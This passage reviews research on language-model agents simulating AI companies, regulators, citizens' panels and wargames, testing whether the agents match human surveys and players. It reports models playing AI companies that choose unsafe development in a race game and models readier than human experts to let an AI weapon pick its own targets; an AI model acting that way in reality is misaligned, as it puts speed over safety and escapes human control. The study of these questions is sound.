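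Buscemi and colleagues recommend that governments keep the cost of regulation manageable and ensure regulators can catch developers who break the rules. The advice is sensible, but it follows directly from the payoff table. A trusted developer benefits from complying only if the regulator is strict, and the regulator has reason to be strict only when doing so costs little or is well rewarded. Real governments would still have to find out whether their own costs and penalties resemble the ones in the game.

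### AI companies played by their own models

An open-source simulation from 2026 puts AI companies in a race to AGI, with each company played by a model it developed. Claude plays Anthropic, GPT plays OpenAI, Gemini plays Google DeepMind, and DeepSeek's model plays DeepSeek. A game lasts three one-year turns. A company can take up to two of seven actions per turn: buying computing power, expanding its country's infrastructure, investing capital, building influence, publishing a narrative, weakening a competitor, or lobbying its government. The companies can also exchange short messages.

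The simulation's creators ran a few dozen test games and describe the results as preliminary. Claude improved most relative to its starting position. Games in which companies exchanged more messages had higher global prosperity scores, although companies already inclined to cooperate might simply have written more. DeepSeek kept moving towards transparency and democracy, against the values on its role sheet, and the creators are not sure why.

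A pause was almost impossible in this simulation because a company could refrain from buying chips but could not sign an agreement, inspect a rival or punish a breach. The creators list international agreements with verifiable compliance among the features they might add.

The scoring also strongly influenced whether the companies raced. Each company's score combined a formula based partly on its resources with a rating of how well aligned its behaviour was. When the creators gave the formula more weight, the agents bought computing power and invested. When they gave the rating more weight, the agents held back. Both results depended on the chosen weights, so a reader who saw only one could mistake it for evidence that AI companies are doomed to race, or that they are capable of restraint.

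The ratings came from a panel of Claude, GPT and Gemini, so of the four companies, only DeepSeek had no model among the judges. This makes Claude's good result hard to interpret, though it does not prove that the panel was biased.

### A market for AI tests, taken apart

Other researchers have simulated whole markets. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) uses language-model agents to simulate AI adoption. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates the companies, funders and regulator around AI benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. The benchmark simulation is the best example of how to separate what the agents did from what the designers built in, because Dave, Truong and colleagues did much of that work themselves.

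Each run simulates 40 months. Six AI companies divide their budgets between research, safety and product development. Funders decide whom to finance, a regulator decides when to intervene, and 51 groups of consumers choose among the companies' models. Each model has a skill level in reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and acting as an agent.

| Part of the simulation | What determines it |
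|---|---|
| How companies divide their budgets | Language models |
| Which companies receive funding | Language models |
| When the regulator intervenes | A language model, choosing from a fixed ladder of measures |
| Which company consumers choose | Fixed rules |
| What the media report | Fixed rules |
| How severe an accident is | A random draw with fixed odds |
| Which skills each benchmark rewards | The designers' numbers |
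| Which skills consumers need | The designers' numbers |

Transcripts from a simulation like this can easily mislead. In one run, the leading company suffered a critical accident and lost 36 percentage points of market share in a single month. The regulator ordered an audit five months later. A random draw set the accident's severity and fixed rules determined how many consumers left, but the transcript reads like a warning about slow regulators.

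Dave and colleagues studied what happens when benchmark operators keep their questions secret. Secrecy should stop developers from training for the test, so that scores better reflect how useful a model is. They measured the gap between each model's published score and the satisfaction of the consumers whose needs best match the test. They compared a simulated world with only public benchmarks to one with only private benchmarks. They ran each ten times with Claude Sonnet 4.6 making the decisions and 50 times with simple rules instead.

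With the language model in charge, secrecy narrowed the gap on 10 of the 13 benchmarks and widened it on three, which tested clinical reasoning, legal reasoning and following instructions. The gap on those three widened in all ten runs. This is surprising and useful if it holds in the real world, because evaluators often assume that secrecy improves a test.

The widening comes from how the simulation represents secrecy. A private benchmark in this world gives slightly different weights to the six skills than its public version does. The change in a company's score is therefore

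Δ*s* = *c* · (*w*′ − *w*),

where *c* is the list of the company's skills, *w* the public weights and *w*′ the private ones. To take an invented case, a company has a skill of 0.5 in knowledge and 0.7 in reasoning. A public medical test with weights of 0.65 for knowledge and 0.35 for reasoning gives it 0.57. If the private version weights both skills equally, the score rises to 0.60. The company's model is no better and its users are no happier, so if the score was already too flattering, the gap widens.

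Dave and colleagues checked how much of their result this arithmetic explains. They used both sets of weights to score the companies' skills at the end of each run. This reproduced the direction of the change on all 13 benchmarks. In the runs without a language model, the weights accounted for 93 to 96 per cent of the change. When they kept the questions private but did not change the weights, the consistent widening disappeared.

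The companies' decisions mattered in one respect. The same calculation with their starting skills gave the wrong direction on three benchmarks, because the companies had not yet invested in the skills that the tests rewarded. But the designers had chosen those skills. When they included a test of professional expertise from the start, the clinical and legal benchmarks never widened in the rule-based runs.

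The language model's reasoning seems to have contributed very little to the main result. Rule-based companies, which could not see whether a benchmark was private, produced a change in the same direction on 12 of the 13 benchmarks. The calculation of the weights' share covers only the rule-based runs, though, so companies run by a language model may have responded somewhat more to secrecy. Dave and colleagues describe the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses rather than predict real markets, and they use the language-model runs mainly to read the agents' reasons and cross-check the direction of results.

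Using language models as agents may have changed the result of another experiment, in which Dave and colleagues briefly tested what happens when evaluators earn money from the companies they test. Market concentration moved in opposite directions with rule-based companies and with companies played by language models. The sample was small, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone builds on it.

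A pause simulation could also use the rule-based control, replacing the simulated company with a one-line rule, such as "train in secret if the expected fine is smaller than the expected profit", and keeping everything else the same. If the pause collapses equally often, the company's speeches and reasoning had no measurable effect on the outcome, and the designer should study the fine and the odds of detection instead.

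Dave and colleagues have also specified, but not yet run, a study that resembles the enforcement of a pause. A company would promise a certain level of safety spending, and the regulator would check some months later and punish a broken promise. The study would test whether companies keep voluntary commitments when they expect an audit.

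## Whether the agents represent people and respond to one another

A simulated debate can stand in for a real one only if the agents start with roughly the views of the people they represent and change those views because of what the others say. Nobody appears to have tested either condition on a debate about pausing AI training. Jang and colleagues tested both on Korean environmental, family and nuclear policy, where they could compare the agents with surveys and a real citizens' panel.

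### Simulated citizens and real surveys

The researchers took 640 fictional Koreans, each with a short life story, from a public collection of personas. There were four for every combination of sex, age group, education and region. The agents chose between two positions on each of eight questions, such as whether environmental protection or economic growth should come first. The human answers came from two national surveys of about 3,000 people each.

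Across demographic groups, the average gap between the agents' answers and the survey was 29 percentage points, and no group's average gap was below 21. The agents also agreed with one another far more than the survey respondents did. Nearly all of them preferred flexible work for parents to higher parental-leave benefits, compared with 61 per cent of real respondents.

The simulation got the level of support wrong, and it also didn't reliably show which groups were more supportive. In 110 comparisons between groups, the agents got the direction right 49 times and wrong 51 times, with 10 ties. They did no better on the 39 comparisons where the human groups differed by more than five points, matching the direction in 14 and reversing it in 19.

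Adding basic demographics to the personas narrowed the gap between the agents and the population, but adding a life story did not narrow it further. The average gap across the eight questions was 41 points with no persona, 30 with sex, age, education and region, and 31 with the life story added. All six models were between 23 and 31 points from the population, and none got the direction right in most comparisons. A smaller test with American personas produced a gap of 33 points.

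The forced choice between two positions did not cause the gap either, since the gap was about as large when the agents answered the original questionnaires. The agents' answers to those questionnaires were also much more alike than real people's. Two agents of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair of options 46 to 47 per cent of the time, compared with 4 to 8 per cent for two real people from the same group. A panel of ten simulated safety researchers could likewise contain only two or three distinct opinions.

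Spelling out an agent's politics can create the opposite error. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) describes simulated American partisans on a social network. When given full political profiles, every Democratic agent called Republicans hypocritical, selfish and mean, and the Republican agents said the same of Democrats. When the researchers removed the political statements, 46 per cent of Democratic agents were willing to follow a Republican, compared with 33 per cent of real Democrats. No version of the profile matched all three human benchmarks. Deleting lines from a role sheet therefore may not fix a simulated campaigner that sounds like a caricature.

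### Changing sides without hearing anyone

Jang and colleagues had the agents debate in rooms of six, with three on each side. The debates looked successful. The agents answered one another's points and nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave, and 35 to 50 per cent of them changed sides over three rounds. A clear majority emerged on six of the seven questions with evenly split rooms.

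Agents in a debate read other agents' arguments and also write several speeches of their own, and either could change their positions. In a sealed monologue, an agent writes its speeches without seeing anyone else's, so any change in its position cannot come from the other agents. In five of the six models, agents ended up with nearly the same positions after monologues as after debates, although a reader of the debate transcripts would naturally conclude that one side had the better arguments. The table shows the results for GPT-6-sol, the main model, in rooms that began with three agents on each side.

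| Position | Supporters out of six after debate | Supporters out of six after sealed monologues |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection before growth | 5.70 | 5.70 |
| Stronger penalties before voluntary efforts | 2.50 | 1.95 |
| Climate adaptation before energy transition | 5.95 | 6.00 |
| Renewable energy before recycling technology | 1.50 | 1.45 |
| Childcare services before a better curriculum | 5.55 | 5.80 |
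| Tax benefits before cash support | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Easier home loans before reserved housing | 5.70 | 5.55 |

The environmentalists' opponents switched to their side just as often in the control, where they heard nobody, so the near-unanimous agreement in the first row does not show that the environmentalists persuaded them. Repeating the survey question alone left the rooms near an even split, so writing the speeches seems to have changed the agents' positions.

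The researchers also filled some rooms with agents who all agreed at the start. When six agents played by GPT-6-luna all initially preferred a better curriculum to more childcare, all six ended up preferring childcare, even though the room had no opponent who could have converted them.

The other agents did have some effect. Switching from monologue to debate changed the number of supporters in a room by 0.32 agents more than rerunning the same monologue did. Most of this difference came from the question about penalties, the only one on which GPT-6-sol's personas were closely divided beforehand. Agents may therefore influence one another more when the model has no strong leaning, and a researcher would have to check whether the model leans strongly on the question of a pause.

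A one-line reminder of their starting side kept most agents on it, apparently because of the agents' own speeches. In one experiment, no agent abandoned a side it had defended in an opening speech. But when the researchers hid agents' own speeches before asking for their stances, 47 per cent changed sides. Hiding an ally's speeches had no such effect. Jang and colleagues could not tell whether the agents were staying consistent, persuading themselves or treating the reminder as an instruction.

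### Drift towards the model's own view

An earlier study, *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues, 2024), showed that simulated debaters drift in a predictable direction. It staged debates between Republican and Democratic agents on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. Each partisan agent had a life story that included its views on all four topics. A third agent, whose entire role was "You are an American", showed the model's default view.

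The default agent hardly moved, and the partisans gradually moved towards it. On three of the four topics it leaned Democratic, so the Republican agent made most of the concessions. The partisans drifted in the same direction when the default agent was absent, so its arguments alone don't explain the shift. Republican agents that debated only other Republican agents also became more moderate. Real people may do the reverse. In a study of Labour and Conservative supporters in England that Taubenfeld and colleagues cite, discussion among like-minded people increased polarisation.

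To test whether the model was causing the drift, the researchers changed the model and kept the roles the same. They asked a partisan agent 100 questions, collected 20 answers to each, and trained the small model Mistral 7B on the 2,000 answers. Training on Republican answers shifted the agents' positions, including the Democrats', in the Republican direction. Training on Democratic answers had the opposite effect.

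These experiments used GPT-3.5-era models, but later studies have also found partisan agents moving toward their opponents' views. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) describes a climate debate between Llama 3.2 agents in which the Republican increasingly joined the others in opposing a plant because of its environmental impact.

The Korean results cast doubt on the idea of a single default view. GPT-6-sol chose climate adaptation over energy transition 1 per cent of the time without a persona, 19 per cent when told only that it was a South Korean citizen, and 97 per cent with full personas. The debates ended with almost everyone in favour of adaptation, so the agents had drifted towards the side that most personas chose in the survey rather than the answer the model gives without a role. In a pause debate, the model's answer without a role may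 therefore predict the drift less well than the side most simulated stakeholders choose beforehand.

Some research suggests that agents are very open to one another. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) reports an average susceptibility to peers of over 80 per cent. One of the models behind such estimates, the Friedkin–Johnsen model, treats each new opinion as a mixture of the group's current opinions and the agent's starting opinion:

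*xᵢ*(*t* + 1) = *λᵢ* Σ *wᵢⱼxⱼ*(*t*) + (1 − *λᵢ*)*xᵢ*(0).

Here *x* is an opinion, *w* is the weight agent *i* gives to agent *j*, and *λ* is the susceptibility. The equation has no term for the language model's own view. If one agent started at 20 and another at 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the model pulled both towards 50, they would appear to be influencing each other even if neither had read the other's messages.

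*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) separates the two explanations with a control in which the agent reconsiders its estimate without seeing a peer's message. The researchers also measured how often opinions left the range of starting positions. Averaging cannot produce that result, because any average of opinions between 20 and 80 is also between 20 and 80. The Korean room that went from six supporters of a better curriculum to none is an extreme example.

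### A real panel on two nuclear reactors

In 2017 the South Korean government stopped work on two half-built nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, and asked a panel of citizens whether to resume. According to Participedia, a database of public participation projects, the panel had 471 members and ran for 33 days. Members received a 70-page sourcebook, watched online lectures from both sides and put questions to experts. They then met for three days and held four hour-long discussions in groups of nine or ten. In the final vote, 59.5 per cent supported resuming construction (Jung, 2017, *59.5% vs 40.5% for resumption of nuclear project*). The president accepted the result.

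Jang and colleagues built 498 agents, each given the age, sex, province, occupation and party of a real person who had answered the first survey. The sample matched the panel's mix of sex, age and initial opinion. The agents read a short summary of each side's case and debated in groups of six. The table gives the percentage in favour of resuming among those who chose a side.

| | First survey | After information | After debate | After sealed monologues |
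|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

All six models ended with a majority for halting construction, the opposite of the real decision. Five had already differed significantly from the panel in the first survey. The panel's support then rose slightly after its members studied the issue, while support fell in five of the models after the agents read the summaries. Debates and monologues again gave similar results, never more than nine points apart.

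The agents did better at telling groups apart. Where two groups of real respondents differed by more than five points, the models correctly picked the more supportive group in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons. This may be because the agents' profiles included a political party, unlike those of the personas in the earlier survey test. But each model's estimates of support within groups were off by 10 to 32 points on average, so a minister could have learned which groups were more likely to favour the reactors, but not whether a majority did.

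The panel's nearly constant percentages do not show how much opinion changed, because they leave out the undecided, who fell from 35.8 to 3.3 per cent of the panel. This implies that supporters of resuming grew from about 37 to 57 per cent of all members and opponents from about 28 to 39 per cent. *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the 'Public Opinion' in South Korea* (Isozaki, 2018) reports that most of those undecided at the start ended up in favour. When the agents could reserve judgement, between 11 and 67 per cent did so at the start, depending on the model, but the final three-way split still differed substantially from the panel's.

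The yes-or-no vote also did not capture a view that mattered to policy. Although most members wanted to finish the two reactors, 53.2 per cent wanted the country to use less nuclear power in the long run. A panel on AI could similarly reject an immediate halt but want slower development, and a debate scored only on the halt would not record that preference.

Leakage did not help the models reproduce the real outcome here. When the researchers asked them directly, without a persona, all six correctly identified the panel's recommendation to resume, but their agents reached the opposite conclusion. Giving the plant a fictional name brought no model more than two points closer to the real result and moved three models further from it.

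The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. They read summaries of about 340 Korean characters from each side, spoke three times and never questioned an expert. The researchers wrote the summaries, so the fall in support may partly reflect which arguments they chose. *The Effects and Antecedents of Perceived Fairness in the Deliberative Process* (2021) found that members of the same panel who considered the process fair were more likely to change their opinions, and the simulation had no equivalent of this. But the limited deliberation cannot explain the errors in the first survey, which the agents answered before they had read anything.

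### Who an argument comes from

To test how much agents respond to one another, Jang and colleagues gave each Shin-Kori agent one argument against its current position, varying only the argument's stated source. GPT-6-sol's agents switched sides 93 per cent of the time when the argument was labelled as their own last speech, 75 per cent when it had no label, 34 per cent when it was attributed to an expert and 18 per cent when it was attributed to another participant. In all six models, agents were less likely to follow an argument attributed to another participant than one with no source, and in five they were also less likely to follow a participant's argument than an expert's.

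People may also trust an expert more than a stranger, so that part of the result is not necessarily unrealistic. The effect of the agent's own name is much odder. Most of the agents adopted the conclusion of a speech that was falsely attributed to them and argued against their own position, whereas most people would object to such a speech.

*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) found the same preference in three smaller models. Labelling another agent's message as the model's own affected the model's answer about 40 times as much as moving the message elsewhere in the prompt. Descriptions of a speaker's reliability also had a large effect. A professor described as having a poor track record was less persuasive than a speaker with no description. In a pause debate, a line about the economist's past forecasts could therefore decide who wins, even if the designer added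 it only as background detail.

Batra and colleagues also found that a speech may not explain why an agent changed its mind. They made agents answer right after reading their peers' messages, before writing any reasoning. Among agents that later changed their answers, 49 to 65 per cent already gave the new answer at this point, compared with 13 to 35 per cent when agents reconsidered alone. If a simulated company announces that it now accepts a pause and gives three reasons, the model may have reached the new position before it produced the reasons.

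### Questions with a correct answer

In many studies, language models debate questions that have a correct answer, such as arithmetic problems or medical exam questions. These debates often outperform a single model, but that success may not carry over to simulated policy debates.

Debate contributes little to this success. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had five agents answer questions from seven benchmarks independently and then debate them. With the small model Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent was right 72.1 per cent of the time on average, the best form of debate reached 73.8 per cent, and a simple majority vote on the five original answers reached 76.9 per cent. With Llama 3.1 8B, the single agent scored 62.0 per cent, the best form of debate 69.9 per cent and the vote 72.4 per cent.

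Voting works because independent errors tend to cancel out. If five agents each have a 60 per cent chance of being right on a yes-or-no question and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right about 68 per cent of the time. In Choi and colleagues' mathematical model, debate does not, on average, raise an agent's confidence in the right answer. Suppose an agent's belief is equivalent to having seen three votes for the right answer and two for the wrong one, so its confidence in the right answer is 3/5. It then sees five answers, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right, and adds them to its count. On average three of the five are right, so its expected confidence is (3 + 3)/(5 + 5), which is still 60 per cent, although a particular debate can raise or lower it.

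The proof assumes that agents only count answers and do not weigh reasons, which are the main thing a debate is supposed to contribute. Batra and colleagues found that agents do respond to reasons. In their main model, the reasoning in a peer's message accounted for 69 per cent of its influence and the bare answer for the rest. Yet the reasons did not reliably make answers more accurate. Debate improved on the initial vote by only about one percentage point in two models and by an uncertain amount in the third.

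Unanimous wrong answers were also 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common after debate than when agents reconsidered alone. After twelve rounds on questions that had initially divided them, three debating agents were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents that never communicated. When a group began with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous, it adopted the original majority's answer 73 to 83 per cent of the time. If the lone dissenter in a pause debate has spotted a fatal flaw in the treaty, the final consensus may omit it, so researchers should collect objections before the agents start to agree.

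Batra and colleagues' agents reached agreement by influencing one another, while most of the Korean agents would have agreed without any discussion. The experiments differ in many other ways. Batra and colleagues used identical agents without personas, and some of their debates ran much longer. They also counted how often groups became unanimous, while the main Korean comparison used average support. Agreement in either experiment does not show that a proposal is good.

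Even an excellent record on exam questions would not validate using agents to simulate policy debates. Researchers can use an exam's answer key to tell whether the agents converged on the truth, but there is no answer key for whether to halt AI training, because the answer depends partly on how much risk people will accept and who should bear the cost. The agents in an exam debate also share a goal, while a company and a regulator may understand each other and still want different things, so a simulation in which they all agree by the third round may represent the dispute less accurately than one that ends in deadlock.

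The exam research is relevant to factual questions within a policy debate, such as how many chips an inspector could miss. The results suggest asking several models these questions separately and comparing their answers before any model sees the others' speeches.

### From citizens to organisations

The Korean agents represented members of the public, whereas a pause debate would mostly involve organisations and experts. A government needs a simulated Anthropic to take the positions Anthropic has taken, which a role sheet based on the company's record can state outright, rather than to match a distribution of opinions. The 29-point gap is therefore a reason for caution about anything the role sheet leaves out, since the model filled in missing details badly even for ordinary citizens, but it doesn't estimate how wrong a simulated company would be.

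The findings about interaction probably carry over better, because they concern how a model responds to a transcript. A company's role sheet stays in the prompt throughout and usually states what the company wants, much like the line that kept Korean agents on their starting side. A simulated company may therefore refuse to change its position. That could be realistic, since a good speech will not change a company's interests, but the refusal would come from the role sheet and not from the debate. The American partisans drifted even though their life stories stated their views, so a role sheet is not certain to keep an agent's position fixed.

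A designer can check for both problems by starting some runs with every agent in favour of the pause and others with every agent opposed. If all the runs end at the same point, the model's own leaning is probably determining the outcome. If they all end where they began, the role sheets are probably determining it. To show that an argument matters, the designer has to remove it and see whether the result changes, for example by deleting the evidence that inspectors can find hidden data centres.

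Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated debates to find arguments rather than predict opinion, but had no benchmark for this. Their agents produced many reasons, and about three-quarters of the agents gave reasons for both sides, but nobody has compared these reasons with the ones real Koreans gave. The Shin-Kori sourcebook would make a good benchmark because supporters and opponents of the reactors each wrote a chapter of it. Researchers could run the debate without the summaries, count how many of the sourcebook's arguments the agents find, and ask energy experts whether any additional arguments are sound.

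## Whether the agents decide as human players do

Surveys and citizens' panels can show whether simulated stakeholders think as people do. In a wargame they also have to act, and players with unrealistic opinions might still make realistic moves if the rules push everyone toward the same moves. Researchers can test whether models act as people do by giving both the same game. Nobody appears to have done so with a game about a training pause. The closest test uses a game about a race between AI companies, and the others involve military and diplomatic crises.

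### A race between two AI companies

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play a simple game about AI development. They compared the results with those of 341 people who had played it in an earlier experiment by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, who also worked on the new study. In each round, two companies choose between safe and unsafe development without seeing each other's choice. Safe development adds 1 to a company's progress and unsafe development adds 1.5. Each round also earns the company some points:

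| Company's choice | Points if the rival is safe | Points if the rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

Unsafe development therefore earns more in every round, whatever the rival does. The game lasts at least five rounds, and from the fifth on it has a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. It lasts nine rounds on average, and the players never know which round will be the last. The company with more progress at the end wins a prize of 100 points, which the two split if they tie.

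The winner may then suffer a setback, with probability

*q* = *p* × (unsafe rounds / all rounds),

where *p* is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, depending on the version of the game. A setback wipes out everything the winner has earned, including the prize. The loser never faces this risk and keeps its points, even if it was unsafe in every round.

Even at the highest risk, when *p* is 0.9, a company whose rival is always safe keeps more points on average by being unsafe in a few rounds than in none. Suppose it is unsafe in 3 of 9 rounds. It finishes ahead, with 10.5 units of progress to 9, and has 113.2 points including the prize. Its chance of losing them all is 0.9 × 3/9, or 30 per cent, so it keeps 79.2 points on average. If it had been safe throughout, the companies would have tied and each would have kept 59 points for certain.

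The game leaves out the main reason for wanting a pause, which is that a disaster at one company could harm everybody else. The companies in the game also cannot talk, sign an agreement or inspect each other. Pham and colleagues describe the game as idealised and do not claim that it models real AI companies. The game can still show whether models and people respond alike to a conflict between speed and safety.

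### Similar averages, different players

People chose unsafe development in 56 per cent of the first five rounds. The averages for the seven models ranged from 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 chose it 22 and 33 per cent of the time, and all three Gemini models chose it at least 73 per cent of the time. If a designer used one of these models to play every AI company, the choice of model would largely determine how reckless the companies were.

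GPT-5.4-nano's average, 54 per cent, was very close to the human one. To see whether it also played like a person, Pham and colleagues compared whole sequences of moves, including what the rival did and who was ahead. They used a clustering algorithm, which groups similar sequences without information about who produced them, and found eleven patterns of play. Human sequences appeared in all eleven, but GPT-5.4-nano played differently. 52 per cent of its sequences fitted none of the patterns, the highest share for any group of players.

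The sequences from most of the other models were concentrated in a few patterns. Three mostly safe patterns covered 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's sequences. Two patterns, both beginning with a safe choice by each company, covered all of Claude Opus 5's sequences and 93 per cent of Claude Sonnet 5's.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates how varied people are. The algorithm had 340 human sequences and 60 from each model, so the human sequences helped define the patterns and had more chances to appear in each one. The models also played against copies of themselves, while each person faced another person. Still, if Claude Opus 5 were as varied as the human players, its 60 sequences would be very unlikely to fall into just two patterns.

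The human and AI players also responded to different things. For people, the best predictor of an unsafe choice was whether the rival had been unsafe in the previous round. Claude Sonnet 5 was similar, but GPT-5-nano's choices depended far more on who was ahead. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. People's behaviour changed less sharply with risk, and the original experiment found no clear difference between the two higher risk levels.

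This matters for a pause because the agreement depends on how each side reacts when the other cheats. A simulated company that ignores its rival's last move cannot retaliate, and one that looks only at the official level of risk will keep or break the agreement regardless of what the other side does. Either company could commit a realistic number of violations on average, but for reasons unlike those of human players.

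Most pause proposals would also bind more than two companies. In races with three to five players, GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe 84 to 87 per cent of the time, and GPT-5-nano 16 to 27 per cent. The payoffs and prompt length changed with the number of players, so Pham and colleagues do not attribute these results to the number of competitors alone.

### A line about risk

The human players took a test of their appetite for risk before the race. Their scores had almost no correlation (−0.015) with their share of unsafe choices. For the models, the researchers wrote one of six levels of appetite for risk into the prompt. Moving from the most cautious level to the boldest raised unsafe development by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

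Pham and colleagues conclude that the models treat such a description as an instruction about how to play. For human players, temperament is one of many influences on their decisions, and apparently a weak one in this game. If a role sheet for a debate about pausing AI training describes a chief executive as "comfortable with risk", that phrase could determine whether the company keeps training.

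### Whether a model can follow the game

A model can make a plausible move without understanding the situation it is in. Pham and colleagues therefore tested how well a model understood the race by asking it questions that have correct answers. They collected 685 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small, older model from Alibaba.

| What the question asked for | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| A rule of the game | 97.4% |
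| The points for one round | 100.0% |
| The final score | 53.3% |
| The current state of the race | 37.0% |
| The state after another move | 22.2% |
| The expected payoff | 16.7% |

The model could recite the rules but often got the current state of the game wrong. In a long debate on a pause, a similar model might correctly state that the treaty allows inspections but respond as if inspectors had not already found a hidden cluster. This is another reason to keep the state of the game in ordinary software and include it in every prompt.

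The audit tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not one of the seven models compared with people, so it does not show how well those seven understood the race. Pham and colleagues say a model should pass the audit before anyone interprets its behaviour, but they did not audit the models whose behaviour they interpret. Claude Opus 5 is far more capable than Qwen and would probably do much better. GPT-5-nano is small, and its caution could be a strategy or a sign of confusion.

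Helping a model with the arithmetic may also change its behaviour. When the prompt spelled out how each choice would affect the company's points, progress and risk, unsafe development rose from 52.0 to 60.8 per cent of choices. Each condition had only 30 races, so the increase could be due to chance. If it is real, a designer who adds a summary of the game state to help the model may also be changing the policy result.

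### National security experts in a crisis

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues compared models with much more experienced players. They recruited 107 people with backgrounds in government, the armed forces, intelligence or academia and divided them into 21 teams. Each team advised the US president in a fictional crisis between American and Chinese ships near Taiwan. In the first of two moves, the team recommended rules for using a new AI-controlled weapon. In the second, it recommended a response after the weapon had killed Chinese sailors by mistake.

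GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played the same game separately. In each game, a single model wrote the whole discussion for a team of six, using player descriptions based on the real players, and then chose the team's actions. The researchers ran 80 games for each version of the simulation.

There were 21 possible actions across the two moves. For 13 of them, the rate at which GPT-3.5 chose the action did not differ significantly from the human teams' rate. For GPT-4, the number was 8. With only 21 human teams, a difference had to be large to be statistically significant. If half the teams chose an action, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 30 to 70 per cent. GPT-3.5 may therefore have differed from human players on some of the 13 actions in ways that the experiment was too small to detect.

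The mismatches were few but important. Both models were more willing than the experts to let the AI weapon choose its own targets, and GPT-3.5 often let it fire as well. The researchers also tested leaving out the president's instructions, which were to protect American lives, limit damage to the fleet and avoid escalation, in that order. GPT-3.5 was more likely to fire on Chinese ships with the instructions than without them. It may have given the first two aims so much weight that the third had little effect. A simulated minister told to protect the economy and avoid a disaster could similarly protect the economy with little regard for the risk of disaster.

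The simulated discussions were poor. Players made short statements, rarely disagreed and hardly engaged with what others had said, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Telling the model that the players had to argue before they agreed did not help. Simulated discussion still led the teams to choose more aggressive actions, as the experts did, but it also increased the total number of actions they chose, which moved them further from the experts.

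The most surprising result is that describing everyone on a team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no statistically significant difference to what the team did. In the AI race, by contrast, a line about risk could move a model from nearly always safe to nearly always unsafe.

This may be because the race used newer models and gave each agent a single character, which appeared in every prompt. In the crisis game, one older model had to keep track of six characters and a long briefing. Giving each simulated stakeholder its own agent is therefore probably safer than having one model write the whole debate. A designer can also test whether the role sheets have any effect by using extreme ones. If a company told to stop training at any cost behaves like one told to win at any cost, the model is not using its sheet.

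Lamparth and colleagues expected better models to hold less farcical discussions, and GPT-4's were already better than GPT-3.5's. Both models are now several generations old, so the quality of their dialogue is little guide to that of current models. But the study's design is still useful, because few other researchers have put so many experienced people and a model through the same simulated crisis.

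### Students and six newer models

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models, including ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3, on four exercises that graduate students in the US had already played. The exercises were about the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and an American wildfire. Each group of students represented a government or an organisation and chose an economic, a security and a political action from short menus. All but the wildfire exercise had a second round. The researchers gave the models the same briefings and menus.

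In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students between 25 per cent (Grok) and 54 per cent (Gemini) of the time. In the second, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 per cent. The menus had three to six options, so random choices would match the students' between 17 and 33 per cent of the time. Gemini and Claude clearly did better than that in the first round, but no model did much better than chance in the second, if at all.

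Solopova and colleagues suggest that models and people update their strategies differently as a situation becomes more complex. Their procedure could explain the difference more simply. The students heard and discussed the first-round results before making their second set of choices, but the prompt printed in the paper requires the model to decide both rounds for every country in a single answer. If the researchers used the prompt as printed, the models had to choose their second moves without knowing the results of the first round.

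The wildfire exercise also raised only the first-round scores, because it produced the highest agreement between models and students and had no second round. The fall in agreement between rounds is therefore weak evidence about how models adapt during a game, although the low second-round scores are still a reason to be wary of a simulation's later rounds.

The first-round scores are hard to interpret too, because the study does not report how often two groups of students would have agreed. Gemini's 54 per cent would be about as good as a model could get if two groups given the same country matched only 50 per cent of the time, but poor if they matched 90 per cent of the time. Anyone who compares simulated and human debates on a pause needs at least two human groups in each role to know how much people differ.

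The models explained their choices in similar terms. Between 34 and 38 per cent of each model's explanations relied mainly on stability and avoiding escalation, and cooperation between allies was also common. The models seldom justified an action as a way to weaken an opponent. The exact shares are uncertain because another language model, GPT-4o, sorted the explanations and people checked only some of them.

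A pause debate with this bias would miss some important arguments. For example, a government might support a pause mainly to slow a rival, or sign one while planning to catch up in secret.

### A model in the role of Russia

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a game that George Mason University's National Security Institute ran in November 2025. Fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries faced ChatGPT 4.0, which played Russia. The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform, under naval escort, in Norwegian waters near Svalbard.

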